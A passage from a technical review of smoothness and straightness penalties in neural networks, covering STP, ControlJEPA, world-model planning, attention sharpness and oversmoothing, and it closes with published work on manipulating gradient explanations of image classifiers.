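Huang and colleagues present this as a direct violation of Chinchilla-style scaling laws. Those laws, which date from 2022, predict a language model's next-token loss from its number of parameters and the number of tokens used in pretraining, when it learns language from scratch. The experiment instead measured accuracy on one task, using a Llama model that had already been pretrained on a vast amount of text.

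The smaller training sets did not reduce computation in the main comparison either. With one sixteenth of the data, the model went through the examples 16 times as often, so the number of updates stayed the same. Repeating a few examples many times encourages overfitting, which STP apparently limits. The examples are also synthetic and follow a limited set of rules, so a small sample may contain most of what there is to learn. A fairer test of the claim would be to pretrain models with and without the penalty on several amounts of ordinary text and compare how the loss falls. King and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment comes closest, though it used a different penalty and only one amount of data, and the loss did not improve.

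Ordinary fine-tuning and LLM-JEPA are reasonable baselines, but they also don't show whether a standard defence against overfitting, such as dropout, would save as much data.

A test on suffixes suggests that ordinary fine-tuning had done poorly. Some regular expressions in the dataset end in `.*` and others in `.*.*`. Both endings match the same text, but the shorter one is 35 times as common in the training set. Huang and colleagues measured how often each model produced the right expression for each ending:

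| Ending | Ordinary fine-tuning | LLM-JEPA | STP |
|---|---|---|---|
| `.*` | 29.9% | 68.9% | 88.5% |
| `.*.*` | 28.0% | 32.0% | 68.0% |

They take this as evidence that STP preserves diversity, because it learned the rare ending as well as the common one. LLM-JEPA does seem to have favoured the common ending. But ordinary fine-tuning was almost equally bad at both, so STP's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning looks like higher accuracy in general rather than preserved diversity.

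### Why the spacing of the tokens matters

Huang and colleagues also tried penalising the average turn between consecutive tokens, almost exactly as King and colleagues did. This gave the lowest accuracy of the four families of penalty that Huang's group compared. This may be partly because STP works on the last layer, whereas King and colleagues found that only the middle layers tolerated straightening.

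The two penalties also favour different kinds of path. STP mostly compares tokens that are far apart, so it lets the hidden state zigzag from word to word as long as the path has an overall direction. For example, a path through (0,0), (1,1), (2,0), (3,1) and so on turns by 90 degrees at every point, but a line drawn through only points 0, 11 and 20 turns by about 11 degrees.

Wide spacing also makes it easier to lower the penalty with a steady drift, which straightens a path without making the text more predictable. Suppose the hidden states are otherwise unrelated points, and each token adds a drift a tenth as long as a typical hidden state. $R$ is 1.49 for neighbouring tokens but falls to 0.27 for tokens 30 positions apart, because the drift between them adds up to three times the length of a typical hidden state. A component that only counts tokens could account for much of the straightening.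 Comparing the paths before and after subtracting the average hidden state at each position would show how much.

### Limiting the distance from a line

An angle penalty controls direction but not distance, so a path can curve gently and still end up far from where a straight line would have taken it. Nguyen, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *ControlJEPA*, penalise the distance. They draw a reference line from the hidden state at the start of a segment of text to the one at its end, and split the displacement of every hidden state between them into a part along the line and a part $e_t$ at right angles to it. If $v$ is the vector from start to end, the deviation is

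$$V_t = \frac{\lVert e_t \rVert^2}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

For a line from (0,0) to (10,0), the point (4,3) is 3 away from the line, so its deviation is $9/100 = 0.09$. The method then asks that

$$V_{t+1} \le \gamma V_t + \tau$$

where $\gamma$ is a number below 1 and $\tau$ is a small allowance. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\tau = 0.01$, a deviation of 0.09 may rise to at most 0.0955 at the next token. Since the path starts on the line, repeating the condition gives a ceiling of $\tau(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \tau/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.2 in this example. The path then stays inside a tube around the line with a radius of 0.45 times the line's length. Control engineers use conditions like this to prove that a system will settle down after a disturbance.

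A hidden state that breaks the condition adds to the training loss through the softplus function:

$$R = \text{average of } \ln\!\big(1 + e^{\,V_{t+1} - \gamma V_t - \tau}\big)$$

Nguyen and colleagues used the same six tasks, model families and random seeds as Huang and colleagues. With their method, accuracy on GSM8K and NQ-Open was about 10 percentage points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. It was also higher than with STP, by about 6 points on GSM8K and 4 on NQ-Open. The hidden states also stayed closer to the line when the models generated text on their own, with no penalty applied.

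Some of ControlJEPA's lead over STP may come from tuning. ControlJEPA has three settings to adjust ($\lambda$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$) and STP has one, so a search over ControlJEPA's settings has more chances to find a combination that happens to score well. Nguyen and colleagues argue that their comparison favours the baselines, because they kept the number of epochs and the learning rate that earlier work had chosen for those methods. ControlJEPA also needs datasets that mark where each segment begins and ends. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters.

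The tube does not exist in practice as the theory describes it. During training, the penalty levelled off near $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, which is the value of softplus exactly at the boundary of the condition, not its minimum once the condition holds, as the paper claims. The penalty stays close to this value whether or not the condition holds. The paper's limit on the average deviation is $(\tau + R)/(1-\gamma)$, which comes to about 14 with $R = 0.69$ and $\gamma = 0.95$. Unrelated points have an average deviation of only 0.75, so the limit is too loose to exclude anything.

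What the penalty does is simpler. Near the boundary, softplus has a slope of 1/2, so the penalty is roughly

$$R \approx \ln 2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-\gamma)\,\bar V - \tau\big]$$

where $\bar V$ is the average deviation. It works much like an ordinary penalty on squared distance from the line, with a strength of $\lambda(1-\gamma)/2$. This does not count against the accuracy results, but it means that control theory explains little of them.

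### Too straight to write a sentence

Strict straightness would make language impossible. Suppose every hidden state in a passage lies exactly on a line, $h = h_0 + \alpha v$. The model's final matrix $U$ turns $h$ into one score for every token in the vocabulary. If $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the rows of $U$ for two tokens, the difference between their scores is

$$(u_a - u_b)\cdot h_0 + \alpha\,(u_a - u_b)\cdot v$$

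As $\alpha$ increases, this can change sign only once. If the representation moves steadily forward along the line, the model could switch from ranking "the" above "dog" to ranking "dog" above "the", but never back.

Nguyen and colleagues prove a version of this for paths that are nearly straight. If no hidden state is further than $\delta$ from the line, then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{dist}(p_t, \mathcal{N})^2 \le \tfrac{1}{4}\,\delta^2 \lVert U \rVert^2$$

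Here $p_t$ is the list of next-token probabilities at position $t$, and $\mathcal{N}$ is a two-parameter family of such lists. The factor of 1/4 is the square of softmax's Lipschitz constant. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $\lVert U \rVert = 2$, the right-hand side is 0.01, so the predictions are typically within 0.1 of this family. A model can avoid this limit by enlarging $U$, which makes small deviations affect the predictions more. This loss of variety happens along a single text and differs from oversmoothing, where hidden states become alike as layers are stacked.

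Experiments confirmed that too strong a penalty sharply reduces accuracy. With $\lambda = 0.05$ and a mild $\gamma = 0.95$, accuracy was 86.78%. With a stricter $\gamma = 0.8$, the deviations shrank towards zero and accuracy fell to 28.7%. By the approximation above, this change quadruples the strength of the penalty. That is equivalent to raising $\lambda$ to 0.2, which is outside the range of 0.01 to 0.08 where accuracy had stayed high.

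The safe range may be narrow for some tasks. In a wider search, the best values of $\gamma$ for the synthetic regular expressions were between 0.84 and 0.9, close to the value that caused the collapse. Open-ended tasks such as NQ-Open did best with looser settings of 0.9 or more. A designer would therefore need to retune the penalty for each task, but a general-purpose language model has to do all of them at once.

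Dividing by the length of the line was essential. When Nguyen and colleagues penalised the plain distance $\lVert e_t \rVert^2$ instead, the network shrank all its hidden states together, and accuracy fell to 6.3%. The division rules this out, but a network can still reduce $V_t$ by moving the start and end of the segment further apart. In the successful run, the reference line grew substantially, while the sideways deviations settled at a positive value. The path became relatively straighter mostly because it became longer, as it would with a steady drift.

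### Straight lines between steps of reasoning

Random tokens may be the wrong places to apply a straightness penalty. In a course project, *Semantic Step Prediction*, Yuan (2026) applied STP's formula to solutions of mathematics problems, but only at the boundaries between reasoning steps. A special marker separates the steps, and the penalty straightens the path through the hidden states at successive markers. Yuan used LoRA to fine-tune the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on 6,132 competition problems.

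Yuan measured how predictable the paths had become by extending the last step in a straight line and comparing the result with the actual hidden state at the next marker. The error is the squared distance between the two, divided by the squared length of the actual state.

| Training | Extrapolation error | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.955 | 68.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.600 | 73.0% |
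| STP on random tokens | 0.226 | 66.9% |
| STP on consecutive steps | 0.006 | 73.0% |

The penalty on steps reduced the error 168-fold, compared with 4-fold for random tokens. Most of the improvement came from straighter paths, since the typical turn fell from about 106 degrees to about 10. The extrapolated states also worked as substitutes for the real ones. When Yuan passed them through the model's output layer, the most likely next token matched the one from the real states 93.4% of the time, compared with 19.1% in the original model. Agreement fell to 71.1% two steps ahead and 34.1% three steps ahead.

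Yet the model solved 963 of 1,319 GSM8K problems, exactly as many as after ordinary fine-tuning. A researcher could predict the next state of the model's reasoning by extending a line, but an ordinary transformer has no component that would use such a prediction. Yuan suggests that straight paths might be useful for a model that reasons by passing hidden states forward without writing out every token, but did not build one.

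Straightness also barely distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones when Yuan tested it on a benchmark in which people had marked the errors. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.51 in the original model and 0.56 after training with the penalty.

The lower accuracy of STP on random tokens may not contradict Huang and colleagues' results, because Yuan set the weight of the penalty to 1, 200 times the value they had found best on GSM8K (0.005). A penalty that strong could easily harm a model that would have gained from a weaker one.

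### World models

Straightening has had its clearest success in world models, rather than in language models. A world model predicts the consequences of actions, so a robot can use it to plan. An encoder turns each camera image into a vector, and a predictor estimates the next vector from the current one and a proposed action. The planner then searches for a series of actions whose predicted end point is as close as possible to the goal's vector.

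The planner needs the distance between vectors to reflect how many moves away the goal is. In a U-shaped maze, the two ends may be close together in the image but many moves apart. If the encoder represents the route as a tight curve, the planner will try to cut across it. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, penalise the turn between successive steps, $1 - \cos(z_{t+1} - z_t,\; z_{t+2} - z_{t+1})$, where $z_t$ is the vector for the image at time $t$.

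They also give a mathematical reason to expect better planning. Suppose the next vector is $Az + Ba$, where $a$ is the action. If $A$ is the identity matrix, the vector changes only when the agent acts, and repeated actions in one direction trace a straight line. Let $\varepsilon$ be the norm of $A - I$. The difficulty of planning by gradient descent depends on the ratio between the steepest and the gentlest curvature of the planning cost, and for a plan of $K$ steps this ratio is at most

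$$\kappa(B)^2 \left(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{2(K-1)}$$

where $\kappa(B)$ is how unevenly actions in different directions move the vector. For a plan of five steps, the second factor is about 5 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and about 140 when it is 0.3. Real world models are not linear, so this explains the effect without guaranteeing it.

The table gives success rates for a version that adds a small trainable network to DINOv2, an existing image encoder. In PushT, the agent has to push a T-shaped block into position. "One plan" means the agent carries out its first plan to the end, and "replanning" means it plans again after every few actions.

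| Task | One plan, no penalty | One plan, penalty | Replanning, no penalty | Replanning, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms with a door | 80.0% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 100% |
| U-shaped maze | 44.0% | 94.0% | 81.3% | 100% |
| Medium maze | 72.0% | 82.7% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| PushT | 70.0% | 77.3% | 78.7% | 85.3% |

The gain is largest in the U-shaped maze, where a misleading shortcut is most likely. But success on PushT did not improve when Wang and colleagues compressed each DINOv2 image into a single vector. It stayed at 2% with one plan and fell from 11.3% to 8.7% with replanning. With goals twice as far away, no version succeeded on PushT more than 36% of the time.

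Penalising the size of each step, $\lVert z_{t+1} - z_t \rVert^2$, did not help. Larger weights on this penalty generally made planning worse, because an encoder can shorten every step by giving different situations nearly the same vector. Rewarding straight paths improved planning on the same task.

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes a world model with 15 million parameters whose paths on PushT became steadily straighter during training, even though its loss had no straightening penalty. The model learns to predict the next vector, while a second loss term spreads the vectors out in a bell-shaped cloud so that they cannot all become the same. Its paths ended up straighter than those of PLDM, a rival system whose loss includes a term for smoothness over time. The two systems differ in other ways, so this comparison does not show that the smoothness term made PLDM's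 paths less straight. But it does show that learning to predict can straighten paths more than a penalty aimed at a related property. Wang and colleagues also saw some straightening without any penalty in most of their models.

Adding an explicit straightening penalty to LeWorldModel helps in some environments and not in others, according to Fu and Ning (2026), in *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning*. They point out that such a penalty ignores what the agent is doing. If a robot arm moves right and then up, its path ought to turn. Their alternative compares every pair of steps within a short window and penalises

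$$\big[\cos(\Delta z_t, \Delta z_s) - \cos(a_t, a_s)\big]^2$$

where $\Delta z_t$ is the change in the vector at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the action. Two actions in the same direction should produce parallel steps, and two actions at right angles should produce steps at right angles. This raised success rates by up to 12.6 percentage points over LeWorldModel with ordinary straightening, and by up to 20 points over LeWorldModel alone.

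Text has turns of its own, when the subject changes or an argument introduces a contrast. However, it has no record of actions that could be used to identify which turns a penalty should preserve.

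## When does smoothing remove what a model needs?

A language model needs sharp attention for some tasks. To repeat a name or a date correctly, for example, it has to find one earlier token and ignore the rest. Smoothing the attention map makes that token harder to single out, and smoothing the hidden states makes tokens harder to tell apart. But attention that is too sharp makes training unstable, so the model also needs some smoothness.

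### Picking one token out of a thousand

Suppose a head has to give one token 90% of the weight, and the other 999 tokens all have the same score. If the target's score is higher by $m$, its weight is

$$\frac{e^m}{e^m + 999}$$

This reaches 0.9 when $e^m = 9 \times 999$, so the target needs a lead of $\ln 8{,}991$, or about 9.1. The table shows how three kinds of smoothing affect this row. A blur replaces each number with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour.

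| Smoothing | Target | Each neighbour | The other 997 tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.01% | 10% |
| Blur the weights | 45% | 22.5% | 10% |
| Blur the scores before softmax | 8.5% | 0.9% | 90% |
| Double the temperature | 8.7% | 0.1% | 91% |

Blurring the scores lowers the target's weight much more than blurring the weights does. It halves the target's lead to 4.55, and because softmax is exponential, the target goes from having 8,991 times the weight of a distant token to having 95 times. The 997 distant tokens together then outweigh it. A model trained with this blur could learn to compensate, but it would need a lead of 18.6 to bring the target back to 90% of the weight. If the weights are blurred, no lead is large enough, because one token can never get more than half the weight.

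Induction heads depend on this kind of lookup. When "Anna" appears a second time, for example, the head finds the "Petrova" that followed the first and copies it. With blurred weights, it would copy a mixture in which "Petrova" still has the largest share, but with blurred scores it would copy something close to an average of the whole text. AttentionDrop uses a much milder blur, and Baig and colleagues tested it on images and on translations of at most 128 tokens, where long lookups don't arise.

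Some kinds of smoothing leave lookups almost intact. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that certain alternatives to softmax can keep all their weight on the relevant tokens at any text length, provided those tokens' scores lead the rest by a fixed margin. For sparsemax and a single target, a lead of 1 is enough. Fusedmax adds a smoothing step that lowers an isolated peak by $2\lambda$, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the target needs a lead of about 1.2, however many other tokens there are. Fusedmax subtracts a fixed amount, which makes little difference to a strong peak, whereas a blur shrinks every peak in proportion to its height.

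### Softmax loses focus on long texts

Even without a smoothness penalty, ordinary attention becomes harder to keep sharp as the number of tokens grows. To receive 90% of the weight, a token's score must lead the others by 6.8 among 100 tokens, 9.1 among 1,000 and 16 among a million. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states as a lemma that the lead must grow with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so any fixed lead eventually becomes too small.

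*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that a standard transformer can't keep widening the gap between its highest attention score and the others. Its vocabulary is finite, its feed-forward layers are continuous, and attention only takes averages, so its hidden states, and therefore its attention scores, stay bounded however long the text is. If the highest and lowest scores differ by $\delta$, no token among $n$ can get a weight above $e^\delta / n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

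They measured this spread in two Gemma models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, on a computer program of about 4,000 tokens. The average over heads was 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger. Giving one token 90% of the weight among 4,000 takes a lead of 10.5, so a head with the average spread could give one token at most 7 or 8%. The largest spreads, 14.8 and 32.7, were more than enough. Only a minority of heads can therefore do exact lookup over a text this long, and losing that ability would barely change an average over all heads. Blurring the scores of the smaller model's sharpest head as above would reduce its greatest possible weight on one token from 99.8% to 28%.

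A small experiment by Veličković and colleagues shows that accuracy falls when attention can't stay sharp. They trained a network with a single attention head to find the largest of up to 16 items. Its accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 81.3% with 256, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Lowering the temperature when attention was too spread out raised accuracy slightly, to 57.7% with 1,024 items. Fine-tuning the 2-billion-parameter Gemma with the same adjustment improved its performance on nearly all of thirty algorithmic tasks, such as sorting.

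The adjustment didn't work on Gemma without fine-tuning. Numbers in those tasks often span several tokens, so the model should not focus on only one. A penalty that groups neighbouring tokens could help here, as long as the group stands out from the rest of the text.

Developers of long-context models already sharpen attention by multiplying its scores by a factor that grows with text length $n$. In a simplified model analysed by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, all tokens collapse towards one direction if the factor grows more slowly than $\log n$, while faster growth makes each token attend only to itself, so the tokens stop exchanging information. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) studies random tokens on a sphere in $d$ dimensions and arrives at a different rate, $n^{2/(d-1)}$.

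Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain why such results disagree. The right factor depends on how many competitors have scores close to the top one. If $N(t)$ is the number of tokens within a distance $t$ of the highest score, including the top token itself, the critical factor is of the order of

$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0} \frac{\ln N(t)}{t}$$

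If nine tokens score 0.5 below the top token and another 990 score 2 below it, the near group gives $\ln 10 / 0.5 = 4.6$ and the whole row gives $\ln 1000 / 2 = 3.5$, so the nine closest tokens set the scale. When Qwen-7B-Chat was run on texts longer than its training window of 8,192 tokens, it predicted best when the factor grew as $(\log n)^2$ or slightly faster. In a GPT-2-sized model with 124 million parameters that learned its own factor for each position, the best fit was close to $\sqrt{\log n}$. A penalty with one fixed target for sharpness would therefore suit some models and text lengths but not others.

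The clearest evidence of what flat attention does to a large language model comes from work on making models forget. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning*, Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) raise the temperature in every attention head, which flattens attention. They use models such as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, first trained to memorise facts about 200 invented authors. As the temperature rises, the model becomes much worse at predicting words that carry facts, but only slightly worse at predicting words such as "is" and "the". They then train an ordinary copy of the model to imitate the smoothed one, but only on the facts it should forget.

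After the model unlearned two authors, its forgetting score rose from 3 to 83 out of 100, while its score on everything else stayed at about 76 or 77. When it unlearned twenty authors, its forgetting score reached 78 and the other score fell to 73. Zare Zade and colleagues warn that smoothing attention more broadly could damage associations that the model needs. The smoothed model had no chance to adapt to its new temperature, so a model trained with a smoothness penalty from the start might tolerate smoothing better. The results still matter for testing such a penalty, because a model can keep writing fluently after it has lost access to facts.

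Tight limits on a model's weights can have the same effect. Newhouse and colleagues divide attention scores by the dimension of the key vectors, so if queries and keys have a root-mean-square size of at most 1, the scores lie between −1 and 1. Without further scaling, two scores can differ by at most 2, and one token among 1,000 can receive at most about 0.7% of the attention.

### Why repeated averaging makes tokens alike

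Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average, which brings the vectors closer together. In the extreme case, called rank collapse, every token has the same vector. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is Not All You Need* that a network made only of attention layers approaches this state very quickly.

Two tokens are enough to see why. Let their vectors be the single numbers $x$ and $-x$, and let all the matrices equal 1. The first token's scores are $x^2$ for itself and $-x^2$ for the other token. The weighted average then works out as

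$$x_{\text{new}} = x \tanh(x^2)$$

For small $x$, this is roughly $x^3$. The table compares it with an average whose weights stay at their first-layer values, 0.88 and 0.12.

| Layers | Difference between tokens, fixed weights | Difference, real attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.0005 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.00000000003 |

As tokens grow more similar, their attention weights even out, so each layer averages more thoroughly than the last and shrinks the difference between tokens by a larger proportion. With fixed attention weights, that proportion would stay the same at every layer. Dong and colleagues proved a cubic bound on the difference for any number of tokens, which guarantees collapse if the tokens start out similar enough relative to the size of the weight matrices.

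Real transformers avoid this mainly through skip connections, which add a layer's output to its input. With a skip connection, the first layer in the example would turn a difference of 2 into 3.5. Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from BERT and two similar models, ALBERT and XLNet, and ran them on short Wikipedia biographies. All three collapsed within a few layers.

Feed-forward networks can also counteract the collapse by amplifying small differences between tokens. Dong and colleagues point out that they do this through larger Lipschitz constants, which make the model more sensitive to changes in its input. Limiting those constants to make a model robust therefore weakens one of the mechanisms that keep tokens distinct. Skip connections can make up for this. In a 12-layer network where each layer keeps 11/12 of its input, as in the weighted average that Newhouse and colleagues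 use, about 35% of the original difference between tokens would remain even if the layers added nothing to it.

### NeuTRENO

Complete collapse is rare in working transformers, but partial oversmoothing is common. *Mitigating Over-smoothing in Transformers via Regularized Nonlocal Functionals* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Baraniuk, 2023) reports that the average cosine similarity between tokens is about 0.9 in the last two layers of DeiT-tiny, a 12-layer image transformer, and attributes this to a smoothness penalty implicit in attention.

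Take the graph-Laplacian penalty from earlier, which adds up the squared differences between linked representations, and apply it to the tokens of one input. With link weights $K_{ij}$ that are the same in both directions, its gradient with respect to token $i$'s vector $u_i$ is proportional to $\sum_j K_{ij}(u_i - u_j)$. Start at the value vectors, $u_i = v_i$, and take a gradient descent step of size $1/\sum_j K_{ij}$:

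$$v_i - \frac{\sum_j K_{ij}(v_i - v_j)}{\sum_j K_{ij}} = \frac{\sum_j K_{ij}\, v_j}{\sum_j K_{ij}}$$

If $K_{ij}$ is the exponential of the attention score, the right-hand side equals the output of attention, so each attention layer takes one step towards making the tokens alike. The derivation requires queries and keys to be the same, which ordinary attention does not. But using a trained model's separate queries and keys hardly changed the direction of the step (cosine similarity of about 0.97).

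Their remedy, NeuTRENO, adds a second penalty for moving too far from the token's value vector in the first layer, $v_i^0$. The attention output becomes

$$u_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j + \lambda\,(v_i^0 - v_i)$$

This changes the network's architecture and adds no term to the training loss. In the two-token example with $\lambda = 0.6$, the difference now settles at 0.84 instead of vanishing.

| Model and task | Ordinary | NeuTRENO |
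|---|---|---|
| DeiT-tiny, ImageNet accuracy | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| DeiT-small, ImageNet accuracy | 80.0% | 80.7% |
| DeiT-tiny, outlining objects in photographs (overlap score) | 35.7 | 37.2 |
| Small language model, WikiText-103 perplexity (lower is better) | 34.3 | 33.7 |
| BERT-base, exact answers on SQuAD | 80.8% | 81.4% |

The gains are small but consistent. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the improvement was several times the variation between runs. Making tokens less alike also made DeiT-tiny slightly more robust, raising its accuracy on a set of naturally misleading photographs from 6.9% to 8.2%.

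The results don't prove that oversmoothing limited the ordinary models' performance. NeuTRENO also gives every layer direct access to information from the first one, which could help for other reasons. Cosine similarity is also an imperfect measure of lost information. The vectors (1,0) and (0,1) have a similarity of 0, but adding (2,2) to both raises it to 0.92 without changing the difference between them.

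NeuTRENO's benefit depends on the strength of its added term, $\lambda$. On the object-outlining task, it beat the ordinary model for $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 1, but its score fell to 26.3 at $\lambda = 2$. Overshooting is a likely reason. In a stack that only repeats the formula, any deviation that attention averages away returns at the next layer multiplied by $-\lambda$, so it grows when $\lambda$ is above 1. A poorly chosen penalty on hidden states can also have the opposite effect to NeuTRENO's, as when ControlJEPA's unscaled version shrank them all together.

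### When attention becomes too sharp

The opposite failure is attention entropy collapse, in which heads put nearly all their weight on a few tokens and training becomes unstable. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) found low attention entropy and unstable training together in models for images, speech and translation. When they doubled the learning rate of an image transformer, its attention entropy fell to nearly zero and its loss diverged.

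They also proved how low the entropy can go. For $T$ tokens, let $\sigma$ be the spectral norm of the combined query-key matrix multiplied by that of $XX^\top$, where $X$ holds the token vectors. The entropy of a row is at least

$$\ln\big(1 + (T-1)\beta\big) + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{T(T-1)}\,\beta}{1 + (T-1)\beta}, \qquad \beta = e^{-\sigma\sqrt{T/(T-1)}}$$

With 1,000 tokens, the minimum attention entropy is 6.4 when $\sigma$ is 5, close to the maximum of 6.9. It drops to 0.48 when $\sigma$ is 10 and to 0.005 when $\sigma$ is 15. Modest growth in the weights can therefore let attention go from nearly flat to almost completely concentrated.

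The lookup with 90% of its weight on one token has an entropy of about 1.0, so low entropy alone does not indicate failure. The token chosen in a useful lookup depends on the text, whereas *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) describes a collapsed head as attending to the same few tokens whatever the input.

To test whether sharp attention causes instability, Zhai and colleagues suddenly cut the attention temperature of an image transformer to a tenth of its value. When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, training became unstable. When they did it at epoch 50, the model recovered but its final accuracy was lower. This suggests that excessive sharpness can cause instability, though they still describe the causal link as unclear.

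Their remedy, σReparam, replaces each weight matrix $W$ with

$$\widehat{W} = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma(W)}\, W$$

where $\sigma(W)$ is the spectral norm and $\gamma$ is a learned number that starts at 1. Spectral normalisation is the same formula with $\gamma$ fixed at 1. Letting $\gamma$ change made a large difference: ViT-B reached 82.2% accuracy on ImageNet with σReparam and only 69.8% with spectral normalisation. An ordinary training recipe gave 81.8%, but it diverged in seven of eight combinations of settings, whereas σReparam converged in all eight. On a very deep translation model, with 100 layers to read the source and 100 to write the translation, two of three ordinary runs failed and none did with σReparam. But the ordinary run that succeeded translated slightly better, with a BLEU score of 29.2 against 28.0.

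Giorlandino and Goldt treat rank collapse and entropy collapse as two sides of one transition. For a randomly initialised head and $T$ unrelated tokens, attention is nearly uniform when the standard deviation of its scores is below about $\sqrt{2 \ln T}$, or 3.7 for 1,024 tokens, and becomes concentrated above that. The theory is exact only for infinitely long texts, and in practice the change is more gradual. They trained a 60-layer BERT on simple children's stories from starting points on both sides of the transition, and it failed to learn when it started in either kind of collapse. Training succeeded with small initial query and key weights and strong skip connections, so attention should start smooth and become sharp as the model learns.

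By 2025, the usual remedies acted on queries and keys. *Controlling changes to attention logits* (2025) lists σReparam alongside QK normalisation, which rescales the query and key vectors, and QK clipping, which shrinks their weight matrices only when scores exceed a threshold. Moonshot's large language model Kimi K2 used QK clipping, which *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as intended to prevent excessive scores.

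*One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026) tested where such a correction should act. In training runs with low-precision arithmetic, clipping the query and key weights rescued both failing runs, with final losses of 3.67 and 3.70. A correction inside the softmax, applied at the same moment, left the losses at 6.45 and 8.07. Capping the scores also worked, but only when the cap reduced the gradients flowing back to the queries and keys.

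Collapse seems to be rare in finished models. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) measured how far the largest squared key length in each head exceeds the average, because a head with one very long key tends to attend to it constantly. Of 5,888 heads in 16 language models with up to 7 billion parameters, 99.8% were below the proposed warning threshold of 5. The threshold comes from these same models, so it still needs testing during training. Collapse can also have causes other than key length.

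### Which parts to leave alone

Induction heads and other heads that retrieve particular tokens are the first to exempt from a penalty on sharp attention. Tasks that depend on these heads, such as recalling facts, copying names and finding a detail in a long document, are most at risk. The penalty is less harmful to heads that mostly attend to nearby tokens. The last layers are a poor place to apply penalties that pull the hidden states of different tokens together, because tokens are already most alike there in the image models that NeuTRENO was built for. Straightness penalties may need different exemptions, because only the middle layers of King and colleagues' small GPT-2 tolerated one.

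A smoothness penalty with a small $\lambda$ can leave useful lookups intact. Under a total variation penalty, putting all of a row's weight on one token adds a penalty of up to $2\lambda$, so training will keep the lookup if it lowers the task loss by more than that. Suppose a lookup raises the probability of the right token from 0.50 to 0.55, which lowers the task loss by 0.095. Training will keep the lookup at $\lambda = 0.01$, where the penalty is 0.02, but not at $\lambda = 0.1$, where it is 0.2.

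This reply is sound but incomplete. It implies that the penalty first removes the lookups that reduce the loss least, so ordinary test scores may not reveal the damage. If one token in 1,000 depends on a lookup and its loss rises by 3, the average loss rises by only 0.003. An unchanged validation loss, like the one in King and colleagues' experiment, can't rule out harm to exact recall. Detecting that harm would require a separate test of copying and retrieval.

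A better defence is a one-sided penalty, which acts only when a head passes a set limit. Kimi K2 clips each head this way, and Jha and Reagen's entropy penalty does not apply to small deviations from its target. Such a rule can restrain an extreme head without flattening the others. So far these rules have stabilised training, but nobody has shown that they make a language model robust to attack. The limit also has to allow for text length. If it permits a score lead of 10, a head can put 90% of its weight on one token among 1,000, but only 2% among a million.

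## Do smoother networks give more reliable explanations?

Smoothness penalties make the explanations of image classifiers more stable, often with little loss of accuracy. Few researchers have checked whether the explanations also become more faithful. The evidence is even weaker for attention weights, which people often read as explanations of language models.

### Changing the explanation but not the prediction

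A gradient explanation of an image classifier's decision is a map that is brightest at the pixels where a small change would most affect the winning class's score. A doctor might use such a map to check that the classifier based its diagnosis on the tumour and not on a label in the corner of the scan.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can forge these maps. They took the map of one photograph as a target, $h^t$, and searched for a slightly altered version $x'$ of another photograph $x$ that minimises

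$$\lVert h(x') - h^t \rVert^2 + \gamma \lVert g(x') - g(x) \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the explanation, $g$ is the network's output, and $\gamma$ sets how strictly the output must stay the same. The search differentiates the explanation, which is already a derivative. For a ReLU network this second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so they ran the search on a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU, then tested the finished image on the original.

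An altered picture of a dog produced the explanation map of a cat picture, and in another case the map showed a message that the explanation was fake. The main tests used VGG-16, a classifier trained on ImageNet, with 100 images for each of six explanation methods. The predicted class never changed, the outputs typically changed by about 0.001, and the altered images looked almost identical to the originals. The attack also worked on three other networks.

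### Why curvature sets the limit

An explanation based on a function's slope can reverse between two nearby inputs even when the output barely changes. For example, $f(x) = x + 0.002 \sin(1000x)$ has slope $1 + 2\cos(1000x)$. At $x = 0$ the slope is 3, so raising the input slightly raises the output. At $x = 0.00314$ the slope is −1, so raising the input slightly lowers the output. The outputs at these two points differ by only 0.003.

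The slope can turn this quickly because the second derivative reaches 2,000. In general,

$$\lvert f'(x') - f'(x) \rvert \le \max \lvert f'' \rvert \cdot \lvert x' - x \rvert$$

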